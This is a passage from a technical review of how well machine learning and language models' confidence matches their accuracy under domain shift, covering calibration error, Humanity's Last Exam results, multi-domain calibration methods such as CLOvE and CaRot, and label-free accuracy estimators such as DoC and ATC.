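$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|$$

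The first part is the error in predicting agreement, which shrinks as the calibration set grows. The guarantee for this part holds only if the calibration and test questions come from the same distribution. The second part is the difference between agreeing and being right, which cannot be measured from unlabelled data, however much is available.

The team fitted the correction on one dataset and applied it to another of the same kind. They also tried a version that predicts agreement from the model's internal state instead of its token probabilities.

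| Confidence | Mathematics, same dataset | Mathematics, other dataset | Question answering, same dataset | Question answering, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Prediction from internal state, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |

Average prediction error does not change, because the models' answers are the same whichever dataset supplies the correction and each dataset is used equally often for testing. In mathematics, however, the ECE of the corrected token probabilities triples and ends up higher than that of the uncorrected ones. Shifts between groups of languages within PolyMath, such as Romance and non-Romance, do less harm, and the correction still lowers the ECE of token probability from 0.135 to 0.081.

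Temperature scaling has the same weakness. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Llama-3.1 on a multiple-choice benchmark that combines general, medical and school science questions. When they fitted the temperature on the benchmark's own questions, the model's ECE was 0.022. When they fitted it on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, the ECE was 0.251, higher than the 0.178 without any correction. Accuracy was 66.8% in all three cases, so a shift can worsen a model's calibration without lowering its accuracy.

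### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported that the leading models of the time had low accuracy and poor calibration on these questions. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, the pattern at first publication was accuracy below 10% with calibration error above 80%.

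The calibration error is similar to ECE but gives more weight to large differences between stated confidence and accuracy. It squares the difference in each bin, takes the weighted average, and then takes the square root. It is never smaller than the ECE or the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so adding it to a model's accuracy gives an upper limit on the model's mean confidence.

By autumn 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39%. The second-place model answered 46.5% correctly and had a calibration error of 20%. Calibration error has fallen as accuracy has risen. The correlation between them is −0.83 across the 53 models for which Scale Labs lists both figures, calculated here from the published values. The figures below come from an encyclopedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam* that reproduces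 some of Scale's results as of May 2026. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit for mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 87% |
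| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77% | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |

The upper limits on mean confidence hardly depend on accuracy. Across all 53 models, calibration error falls by about one point for each additional point of accuracy, as it would if every model stated the same high confidence and some were right more often. Most of the improvement in calibration error since early 2025 may therefore come from better answers rather than better judgement of them. But mean confidence can be at most about 67% for the model in second place, and about 55% for a model with an accuracy of 20.3% and a calibration error of 34%. Among the eight models with accuracies between 17% and 22%, calibration error ranges from 34% to 72%, so models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much they overstate their reliability.

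The way the organisers chose the questions inflated the early errors. They considered a short-answer question only if several leading models had got it wrong, so those models were almost certain to look overconfident, much as people do when quiz writers favour misleading questions. Later models were not used in the selection. Wrong answer keys also inflate measured error, because a model that answers such a question correctly and confidently is scored as both wrong and overconfident. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the keys for text-only chemistry and biology questions might be incorrect.

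None of these figures measures domain shift, since they compare different models on the same questions, in subjects that training data cover widely.

### The effect of training

Developers usually finish a language model with preference training, which rewards answers that people like. According to Jin and colleagues, models are often reasonably well calibrated before this stage and overconfident after it. If a preference-trained model is overconfident on a new domain, the cause may therefore be the training rather than the shift. A researcher has to measure the two effects separately, by changing only the questions for shift and only the model for training.

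Finlay and colleagues' experiments allow both comparisons, although they rewarded correct answers rather than answers people prefer. Training with that reward alone raised ECE on all four datasets for both models, while accuracy rose in seven of the eight cases. So on the same questions, prediction error mostly fell as calibration error rose, whereas under shift both rise. The effects of training and shift also reinforced each other. For the 30B model, this training added 0.025 to the ECE on BigMathDigits, 0.120 on TriviaQA and 0.152 on GPQA. It added only 0.055 on SimpleQA, where the starting model's ECE was already close to its maximum.

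Fine-tuning can produce the same opposition. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each of four preference-trained models, one on Alpaca and one on questions from their multiple-choice benchmark. They tested both versions on the benchmark. The table shows the results for calibration-aware fine-tuning, an existing method designed to restore the calibration that preference training damages. Each cell again gives prediction error and ECE.

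| Model | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on Alpaca | Fine-tuned on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 33.2%, 0.178 | 36.0%, 0.171 | 28.3%, 0.241 |
| Vicuna-7B | 55.3%, 0.058 | 57.9%, 0.175 | 43.6%, 0.239 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 40.3%, 0.112 | 37.5%, 0.181 | 30.7%, 0.237 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.2%, 0.335 | 50.7%, 0.204 | 32.9%, 0.245 |

All four models made fewer mistakes after training on the benchmark's own questions than after training on Alpaca, but all four had a higher ECE. If Vicuna was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 0.80 after training on the benchmark and 0.60 after training on Alpaca. Its confidence would then have been 20 points higher after training on the benchmark, but its accuracy was only 14 points higher. A developer who compared only these two versions would wrongly conclude that unfamiliar data improve calibration.

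Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed the same process over time in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on a set of school science questions, ECE on held-out questions from the same set was lowest early in training. It then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

The first column of the table also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to calibration when models differ in their training. OLMo-2-7B and Mistral-7B had almost the same error, but Mistral's ECE was three times as high. Vicuna had the highest error of the four and the lowest ECE.

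Developers can't avoid the effects of later training just by taking confidence from the pretrained model. Zollo and colleagues had the pretrained versions of five Qwen3 models assign probabilities to the answers of the finished reasoning models. When these probabilities covered the whole response, their AUROC, averaged over five datasets, was between 0.34 and 0.43. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The team's explanation is that the finished models' long chains of reasoning are unlike the text that the pretrained versions learned to predict, which is a kind of domain shift.

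## Does better calibration bring lower error on new domains?

Better calibration doesn't by itself make a model more accurate, because a developer can correct the model's confidence without changing its answers. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim et al., 2023) applied temperature scaling to a fine-tuned image network. This reduced the network's average ECE on five sets of unfamiliar images from 0.219 to 0.126, while its accuracy on them stayed at 57.5%.

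A developer can also improve calibration during training, which changes what the model learns. Wald and colleagues argue that a classifier calibrated on several training domains at once is unlikely to depend on features that are unreliable elsewhere, and so should make fewer mistakes on a new domain.

### Calibration on several domains at once

The argument starts from the two hospitals described earlier, where a score of 0.9 means an 85% chance of illness in one and a 95% chance in the other. The features behind that score must be related to illness differently in the two hospitals, so a third hospital may differ again. If 0.9 meant a 90% chance in both, the features would be more likely to be related to illness in the same way at the third.

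The score here is the predicted probability of one particular label, such as "ill", rather than confidence in the chosen answer. Wald and colleagues call a classifier invariant if, among patients with the same score, the share who are ill is the same in every training domain, such as each hospital. A classifier that is calibrated in every domain is invariant, because 90% of patients scored 0.9 are ill in each one. An invariant classifier may not be calibrated, but a single remapping of its scores calibrates it on every training domain without raising its mean squared error. For example, if 80% of patients scored 0.9 are ill in every hospital, the classifier is overconfident at that score, and replacing 0.9 with 0.8 corrects that score in all of them.

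### The theorem

Wald and colleagues prove a stronger result for linear classifiers, which add up the features with fixed weights and turn the sum into a probability. They assume that all the features follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Stable features have the same distribution among ill patients in every domain, and likewise among healthy patients. The other features are spurious, and their relation to illness varies between domains. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated on more than twice as many training domains as there are spurious features, and the domains are in "general position", it must give every spurious feature a weight of zero. It is then calibrated on every new domain of the same kind.

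The proof compares how much a given sum reveals about the label in each domain. Let the features have means $+\mu$ for ill patients and $-\mu$ for healthy ones. In domain $i$, the logarithm of the odds of illness rises in a straight line with the sum, and its slope is twice

$$\frac{w_{\text{stable}}^\top \mu_{\text{stable}} + w_{\text{sp}}^\top \mu_i}{w_{\text{stable}}^\top \Sigma_{\text{stable}} w_{\text{stable}} + w_{\text{sp}}^\top \Sigma_i w_{\text{sp}}}.$$

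Here $w$ stands for the weights, $\Sigma$ for the covariances of the features, and "sp" for spurious. Calibration requires the same slope in every domain. Setting the weights on the spurious features to zero achieves this, because everything that depends on $i$ disappears. General position means that the domains differ enough to rule out other solutions, and almost every possible set of domains satisfies it.

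An invented example with one stable and one spurious feature shows why two domains may not be enough. The domains are hospitals, and half of the patients in each are ill. The stable feature has class means of ±1 and a variance of 1 in every hospital. One classifier adds the two features, while the other uses only the stable one.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature, mean if ill | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
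| Spurious feature, variance | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ratio in the formula, both features | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction error, both features | 7.9% | 11.0% | 50.0% |
| Prediction error, stable feature only | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The ratio is 1 in hospitals A and B, so the classifier that uses both features can be perfectly calibrated in those hospitals, and it makes fewer mistakes there. In hospital C it does no better than a coin toss, although its mean confidence is about 0.83. If the developer had also required calibration in hospital C, the weight on the spurious feature would have had to be zero.

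The theorem's assumptions are demanding. It requires exact calibration, which no one can verify on a finite sample, and a model with 500 spurious features would need more than 1,000 training domains. It also assumes that illness is equally common in every hospital. If it isn't, even a classifier that uses only stable features will be miscalibrated in some of the hospitals. The theorem doesn't guarantee high accuracy either, since a classifier that predicts the base rate for every patient also meets its conditions. Wald and colleagues therefore treat it as motivation for their methods rather than a full justification.

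### A two-bit example

Another example is a simplified version of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits printed in red or green. It has only two features, shape and colour, with two values each. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but some labels are deliberately wrong. Suppose the digit's shape matches the label in 75% of images in every domain, while its colour matches in 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in another and 10% in the new domain. The table gives the chance that the label is "high".

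| What the image shows | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both suggest "high" | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Shape suggests "high", colour "low" | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Shape suggests "high", colour ignored | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Colour suggests "high", shape ignored | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A classifier that uses colour can't be calibrated on both training domains, because the same image would need two different scores. One that uses only shape and predicts with a confidence of 0.75 is calibrated on both. One that always outputs 0.5 is also calibrated on both, so a developer must require some accuracy as well.

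Calibration on the pooled training data doesn't ensure low error on a new domain. A classifier that follows colour with a confidence of 0.85 is perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the training domains, and its ECE in each is only 0.05. On the new domain, it is right 10% of the time and its ECE is 0.75. Choosing a classifier by training accuracy would also favour colour over shape, since colour gives the right answer in 85% of the training images and shape in only 75%.

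### Selecting, correcting and training models

To use this idea, Wald and colleagues propose choosing, among models with acceptable in-domain accuracy, the one with the lowest average ECE over the training domains. They also propose correcting a trained model with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from the model's scores to the observed frequencies of the label. The usual version pools the data from all domains, while their "robust" version minimises the squared error in the domain where it is largest.

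The third method, CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments), adds a penalty to the training objective. For $m$ examples from one domain, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-p_i)(c_j-p_j)\,k(p_i,p_j),$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $p_i$ is the confidence, and $k$ gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. If answers with confidence 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, the differences $c_i-p_i$ average −0.2, so the products for different examples average 0.04. If the model is calibrated, they average zero. CLOvE adds up the penalties of the separate domains, so overconfidence in one can't cancel underconfidence in another.

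On Colored MNIST, the team trained 100 networks with each of three methods: ordinary training, CLOvE, and the earlier invariant risk minimisation. Average in-domain ECE had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy on the new domain, so networks with lower ECE tended to make fewer mistakes there. The invariant risk minimisation penalty had a correlation of only −0.59 with that accuracy. Colour is the only misleading feature in this dataset, and it affects both calibration across the training domains and accuracy on the new one. The correlation with ECE could easily be weaker on real data.

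The team also tested model selection. The network with the highest in-domain accuracy (85%) classified only 11% of images correctly in the new domain. Selecting by ECE gave a network with 65% accuracy there, but only when the team accepted networks with in-domain accuracy below 75%. When they required more, accuracy on the new domain dropped sharply. A developer without labels from the new domain wouldn't know where to set that minimum.

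Their selection procedure first recalibrates every candidate, a step they call crucial. Suppose one network is overconfident by 0.10 at every score in two equally large training domains, while another is overconfident by 0.05 in one and underconfident by 0.05 in the other. The second has the lower average ECE. But a single correction across both domains can remove the first network's error and not the second's, because the second's error differs between domains. Only such a difference suggests a spurious feature, so choosing by average ECE without recalibration can select the wrong model.

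### Results on real data

Wald and colleagues also used WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. The table shows the test accuracy of networks trained in the ordinary way, averaged over four runs. In Camelyon17, the networks detect tumour tissue in data from a hospital not seen in training. In FMoW, they classify land use in satellite images, and in CivilComments, they detect toxicity in online comments that mention different demographic groups.

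| Dataset | Original | Pooled recalibration | Robust recalibration | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, worst region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments, by group | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

The gain on FMoW is much larger than the variation between runs. On Camelyon17, the original accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points across the four runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain. CLOvE also improved networks trained with other methods, though for one of them it did slightly worse than plain recalibration on CivilComments.

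These experiments don't prove that calibration caused the gains. The team applied CLOvE by training a small new network on the original network's features, using labelled validation data. This extra training might have raised accuracy even without the CLOvE penalty, but the main results don't include that comparison.

### How recalibration can change answers

The gains from recalibration could have come from isotonic regression but not from temperature scaling. In a yes-or-no task, the model predicts "yes" when the score exceeds 0.5. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and moves no other score across it, whereas isotonic regression can move scores across 0.5 and so change the model's predictions.

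Suppose that, at the training hospitals, 70 of every 100 tissue samples with a score of 0.4 contain a tumour. The original model answers "no tumour" for all 100 and is wrong on 70. Isotonic regression changes the score to 0.7, so the answer becomes "tumour" and only 30 are wrong. If 65% of such samples at a new hospital contain a tumour, the correction raises accuracy on them from 35% to 65%. If only 30% do, accuracy falls from 70% to 30%. The correction helps only if a given score corresponds to roughly the same tumour rate at the new hospital, so a developer should check the scores on data from several hospitals.

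Liu's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE* (2022), tested pooled recalibration on 200 synthetic collections of domains. Recalibration raised accuracy on new domains by 3.2 points for logistic regression, 2.1 for linear support vector machines, 1.5 for neural networks and 0.5 for AdaBoost. It made no statistically significant difference for decision trees, random forests or naive Bayes classifiers.

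Liu also trained 400 neural networks with identical settings on each of three synthetic datasets. The correlation between average ECE over the training domains and accuracy on new domains was −0.84, −0.64 and −0.70. In-domain validation accuracy correlated with accuracy on new domains at only 0.31 to 0.37, and controlling for it barely weakened the correlation with ECE. All three datasets had fewer training domains than the theorem requires, so the relationship doesn't depend on meeting that condition exactly. But the data came from a process much like the theorem's, with spurious features built in, so the results are weak evidence about real images or text.

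### One upper bound for both errors

Oh and colleagues connect calibration and accuracy in another way. They derive an upper limit that applies to both kinds of out-of-domain error and, apart from one term, depends on in-domain data and the size of the model class:

$$\text{out-of-domain error} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{ID}} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{sampling term}$$

The left side can be the out-of-domain calibration error, measured by squared differences. It can also be the squared prediction error plus a measure of how far the true frequencies behind the scores are from zero, minus 1. The terms on the right are:

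- $\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}$ is the in-domain calibration error, also measured by squared differences.
- $d$ is the number of features, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix after standardisation. It is small when some features nearly duplicate others. For two features it is 1 if they are uncorrelated and 0.1 if their correlation is 0.9.
- $\Delta$ is the lowest combined error that any single model of the same kind could achieve on both domains.
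- The sampling term shrinks as the number of in-domain examples grows.

Oh and colleagues call the bound "quite loose". The smallest singular value of standardised features can't exceed 1, so $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least $d$. With 100 features, the right side is at least 100 and neither version of the left side can exceed 1, so every classifier satisfies the inequality, however inaccurate or miscalibrated it is.

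Even a tight shared bound on calibration error and squared prediction error wouldn't imply that the two are correlated. Suppose the bound guarantees that both are below 0.5. Three networks with calibration errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 could have squared prediction errors of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.19. All three satisfy the bound, and would still satisfy a bound of 0.4, but the networks with worse calibration have lower prediction error.

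### What happened when they trained for both

Oh and colleagues still based a training method, CaRot, on the bound. CaRot constrains the network's final projection to encourage varied features. It also uses self-distillation, in which the network learns to match the predictions of a slowly updated average of its earlier versions.

In tests on 111 small networks with synthetic data, an average of in-domain ECE and the inverse of the smallest singular value correlated strongly with both calibration error and prediction error out of domain. In-domain ECE alone was a less reliable guide. Self-distillation alone gave the lowest in-domain ECE (0.131, against 0.153 with only the constraint on features), but the constraint alone gave lower squared prediction error on out-of-domain data (0.193 against 0.217).

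They then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, a set of sketches, and a set of photographs called ObjectNet. The out-of-domain figures in the table are averages over these five sets. LP-FT, FLYP and Lipsum-FT are existing methods for fine-tuning a model without losing accuracy on unfamiliar data.

| Method | In-domain ECE | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain ECE |
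|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.057 | 58.4% | 0.074 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.088 | 57.5% | 0.219 |
| FLYP | 0.064 | 59.4% | 0.184 |
| LP-FT | 0.051 | 59.9% | 0.147 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.038 | 61.0% | 0.091 |
| CaRot | 0.047 | 62.6% | 0.079 |

The five fine-tuned networks rank in the same order on out-of-domain accuracy as on out-of-domain calibration. The network without fine-tuning has the best calibration but the second-lowest accuracy, and including it lowers the rank correlation between out-of-domain ECE and prediction error from 1 to 0.43.

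A comparison with label smoothing gives better evidence about whether improving calibration reduces error. With neither label smoothing nor self-distillation, the network had an in-domain ECE of 0.065 and an out-of-domain accuracy of 59.5%. The two techniques reduced in-domain ECE almost equally, to 0.048 and 0.047 respectively, but out-of-domain accuracy was 59.6% with label smoothing and 62.6% with self-distillation. Label smoothing also cut out-of-domain ECE from 0.180 to 0.126, so it improved calibration in both settings with almost no gain in out-of-domain accuracy.

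Doubling the self-distillation weight from 1.0 to 2.0 raised in-domain ECE from 0.039 to 0.063, but out-of-domain ECE fell from 0.100 to 0.078 and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.2% to 62.5%. The benefit on unfamiliar images therefore can't have come from better in-domain calibration. Self-distillation more likely preserved useful features that CLIP had learned before fine-tuning, which would improve both accuracy and calibration.

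### Evidence against a general rule

Training on more domains can raise accuracy without giving the best calibration. In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021), classifiers trained on three of the four Office-Home domains were more accurate on the fourth than classifiers trained on a single domain. But for Art and Clipart, the domains that differ most from the others, single-domain classifiers had lower ECE after correction with the paper's calibration methods.

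Wenzel and colleagues found that the relationship between ECE and out-of-domain accuracy varied in sign across 172 dataset pairs, which is also evidence against using ECE as a general guide to that accuracy. On FMoW, their better-calibrated networks made more errors on new data, while CLOvE raised accuracy on a version of the same dataset. The two results are compatible, since an ordinarily trained network may have low ECE only because it is less confident overall, which doesn't stop it from relying on a spurious feature.

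## Can average confidence reveal that accuracy has fallen?

Average confidence usually falls when accuracy does, but often by less, so an operator who uses it to estimate accuracy will tend to be too optimistic. The operator can't tell how optimistic, because measuring calibration error requires correct answers, which nobody has yet for a new domain. With labels, the operator could measure prediction error directly, and more precisely than the ECE. With 200 labelled X-rays and an accuracy near 75%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, whereas chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.08 in ten equal bins.

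The correlation between ECE and prediction error therefore can't serve as an alarm for falling accuracy, but it helps an operator judge how far to trust an alarm that uses only confidence.

### Mean confidence as an estimate of accuracy

When mean confidence is used to estimate accuracy, its error equals the confidence gap. The ECE can be larger than the gap, but miscalibration that cancels out between bins does not affect this estimate. When the gap grows with prediction error, mean confidence overestimates accuracy most where the model makes the most errors.

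In *Predicting generalization performance with correctness discriminators*, Yao and Koller (2023) fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model, to turn sentences into formal representations such as database queries. The four test sets differed from the training data, for instance by combining familiar words and phrases in new ways.

| Test set | True accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
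| COGS | 91.4% | 96.6% | 5.2 points |
| TOPv2 | 73.0% | 85.9% | 12.9 points |
| CFQ, first split | 57.8% | 82.5% | 24.7 points |
| CFQ, second split | 22.9% | 74.0% | 51.1 points |

Ranking the four results by mean confidence gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, but the worst model has a mean confidence of about 75% and an accuracy below 25%. Each row describes a separately trained model, so the table doesn't show how the gap between confidence and accuracy grows for a single model.

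Mean confidence can be a good estimate of accuracy. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested 12 kinds of ImageNet network on six sets of new images. Mean confidence was within five percentage points of accuracy, on average, on video frames and on the "Top" version of ImageNet-V2. It was much further off on sketches and artistic renditions. An operator can't tell from the confidence values alone whether their mean is close to accuracy.

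### Difference of confidences

A gap that behaves predictably can be corrected. Guillory and colleagues propose the difference of confidences, or DoC, which is mean confidence in-domain minus mean confidence on the new data. The simplest version assumes that accuracy has fallen by the same amount. Write $a$ for accuracy and $c$ for mean confidence, with the subscripts S for the source (in-domain) data and T for the new data. The estimate is

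$$\hat a_T = a_S - (c_S - c_T),$$

and its error is

$$\hat a_T - a_T = (c_T - a_T) - (c_S - a_S).$$

As an estimate of accuracy on shifted data, mean confidence is wrong by the gap between confidence and accuracy on that data, while difference of confidences (DoC) is wrong only by the change in that gap from in-domain to shifted data. DoC therefore corrects for overconfidence that was already present in-domain, but not for overconfidence that the shift adds.

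To remove that as well, a developer needs at least one shifted domain with labels. If the gap rises by $s$ for each unit of prediction error, confidence falls by only $1-s$ for each unit of accuracy lost, so

$$\text{fall in accuracy} = \frac{\text{fall in mean confidence}}{1-s}.$$

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.90 and a mean confidence of 0.92 at hospital A, where it was developed. At hospital B, radiologists label 200 X-rays and find an accuracy of 0.75, with a mean confidence of 0.86. Accuracy fell by 0.15 and confidence by 0.06, so each point of lost confidence corresponds to 2.5 points of lost accuracy, and $s$ is 0.6. Hospital C has no labels, and mean confidence there is 0.80. The three possible estimates of its accuracy are:

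- 0.80 from mean confidence alone
- 0.78 from the simple version of DoC, because confidence fell by 0.12
- 0.60 from DoC with the slope from hospital B, because 2.5 × 0.12 is 0.30

The last estimate is right if the same slope holds at hospital C, but even then it is imprecise. The accuracy at hospital B has a standard error of about 0.03, so the true ratio could easily be 2 or 3 instead of 2.5, which would put the accuracy at hospital C at 0.66 or 0.54. The estimate gets less precise as $s$ approaches 1. With $s$ at 0.9, a one-point error in mean confidence becomes a ten-point error in the estimate, and with $s$ at 1, confidence doesn't move, so there is nothing to correct.

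The slope may also differ at hospital C. If technicians there put misleading marks on the films, accuracy might again be 0.60 while mean confidence stays at 0.90. The corrected estimate would then be 0.85.

Guillory and colleagues fitted the slope on artificially corrupted photographs, which are easy to produce with labels, and then tested it on other shifts. The table shows the average error of each estimate, in percentage points.

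| Estimate | New corruptions | New images | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Mean confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| DoC with a slope fitted on corruptions | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

On new images, the fitted slope cut the error of mean confidence by almost half. The simple version of DoC, which needs no labels from shifted data, had an error of 7.2 points on these images. None of the methods estimated accuracy well on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. Fitting the slope on natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced the error on ImageNet-A from 38.9 to 29.3 points, so the labelled domain used for fitting should resemble the domain where accuracy will be estimated. For a network trained with artificially altered images, a slope fitted on corruptions brought no improvement on new images, probably because corruptions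 no longer differed much from its training data.

Guillory and colleagues also measured how far the new images lay from the training images in the network's internal representation. One such measure, the Fréchet distance, predicted accuracy as well as DoC did on new corruptions, but on new images it did worse than mean confidence. How different the data look is therefore not a reliable guide to how much accuracy the model loses.

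### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, doesn't need labels from any shifted domain. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use the number of answers with low confidence instead of the average. With invented figures, the method works as follows:

1. The developer runs the model on 1,000 labelled in-domain images and finds 100 mistakes.
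2. The developer finds the threshold below which exactly 100 of the images fall. Suppose it is a confidence of 0.62.
3. At the new site, the operator runs the model on 1,000 unlabelled images and counts those with a confidence below 0.62. Suppose there are 350.
4. The estimated prediction error is 35%, and the estimated accuracy is 65%.

The model may classify some images below the threshold correctly and some above it incorrectly. In-domain, perhaps it gets 60 of the 100 images below the threshold wrong, along with 40 above it, so the 40 correct answers below balance the 40 mistakes above. The estimate for the new site is right if these two numbers are still equal there, for example if the model gets 100 of the 350 images below the threshold right and 100 of the 650 above it wrong. If a misleading feature raises the number of mistakes above the threshold from 100 to 250, the true error is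 50%, but ATC still gives 35%.

ATC can be exact even when a model is badly calibrated, because halving every confidence value also halves the threshold and leaves the number of images below it unchanged. It can also fail when the model is perfectly calibrated. The model in the earlier example is right on 95% of easy images and 60% of hard ones, with matching confidence, and we now assume that its confidence on hard images varies slightly around 0.60. At the first hospital, 20% of images are hard and the error is 12%, so ATC sets the threshold to put 12% of images below it, all of them hard. These make up 60% of the hard images. At the second hospital, 80% of images are hard, so 48% of all images fall below the threshold. ATC therefore estimates an accuracy of 52%, while the true accuracy and the mean confidence are both 67%.

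In practice, ATC seems to estimate accuracy under shift better than mean confidence does. Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text datasets. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points, using DoC without a fitted slope. All columns except the first show results after temperature scaling on in-domain data.

| Test data | Mean confidence, unscaled | Mean confidence | DoC | ATC |
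|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 24.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| FMoW satellite images | 33.5 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Non-living objects, familiar kinds | 26.4 | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| Non-living objects, new kinds | 41.7 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

Comparing the errors of mean confidence and DoC shows how much of the overconfidence came from the shift. On FMoW, the unscaled network was overconfident by about 33 points, but DoC without scaling misestimated accuracy by only 5.9 points, so most of the overconfidence must already have existed in-domain. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, DoC without scaling misestimated accuracy by 13.6 points, so the corruption added considerable overconfidence.

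All the methods did badly in the last row, where the classes stayed the same but their members were new, as if a network had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. Garg and colleagues used a similar dataset of animals to test whether a fitted slope carries over, fitting DoC on labelled shifts among familiar kinds and applying it to new kinds. The fit reduced the error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without any labelled shifts. A correction fitted on one labelled domain can therefore be useful on the next, but it isn't dependable if the kind of shift changes.

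ATC can also greatly overestimate accuracy. On the second CFQ split, Yao and Koller's model was right 22.9% of the time, but ATC estimated 56.9%. DoC estimated 74.3%, which was no better than mean confidence because the model's mean confidence almost matched its accuracy in-domain. ATC was closer, but a developer who relied on it could still have deployed a model that fails on most inputs.

Yao and Koller therefore estimate a range instead of a single value. They train five further models to judge whether an output is correct, using wrong outputs from early stages of training as negative examples. The upper limit is the share of outputs that at least one judge accepts, and the lower limit is the share that all five accept. On the second CFQ split, judges based on T5 gave a range of 22.4% to 36.1%, which just includes the true accuracy. Across five datasets and two types of judge, nine of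 the ten ranges included the true accuracy, and the tenth missed it by half a percentage point. The range shows the operator that the estimate is uncertain, but it isn't guaranteed to include the true accuracy, because the judges may also fail on unfamiliar data.

### Disagreement between models

A developer can also train two networks on the same data, using the same method but different random choices, and count how often their answers differ on the new inputs. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* gives a condition under which this disagreement equals the prediction error.

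If we train a great many such networks, there may be some patients whom 70% of the networks call ill and 30% call healthy. Two networks picked at random disagree about such a patient with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. If the votes are calibrated, 70% of these patients are ill. A random network is wrong when it calls an ill patient healthy or a healthy patient ill, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, also 0.42. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that, for any number of labels, expected disagreement equals expected error if the votes are calibrated for every class.

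If the networks at another hospital still split 70 to 30 but only 40% of these patients are ill, disagreement stays at 0.42 while the error rises to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54. If every network relies on the same technicians' mark, they may all make the same wrong prediction.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the condition may be of little practical use. They show that the calibration of such an ensemble can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an operator most wants the estimate, and that checking calibration on new data requires labels. Mean confidence from a single network faces the same obstacle. In the experiments by Garg and colleagues, accuracy estimates based on disagreement were off by 6.2 points on newly collected ImageNet images and by 17.9 on Amazon reviews, where mean confidence after scaling was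 off by 2.4.

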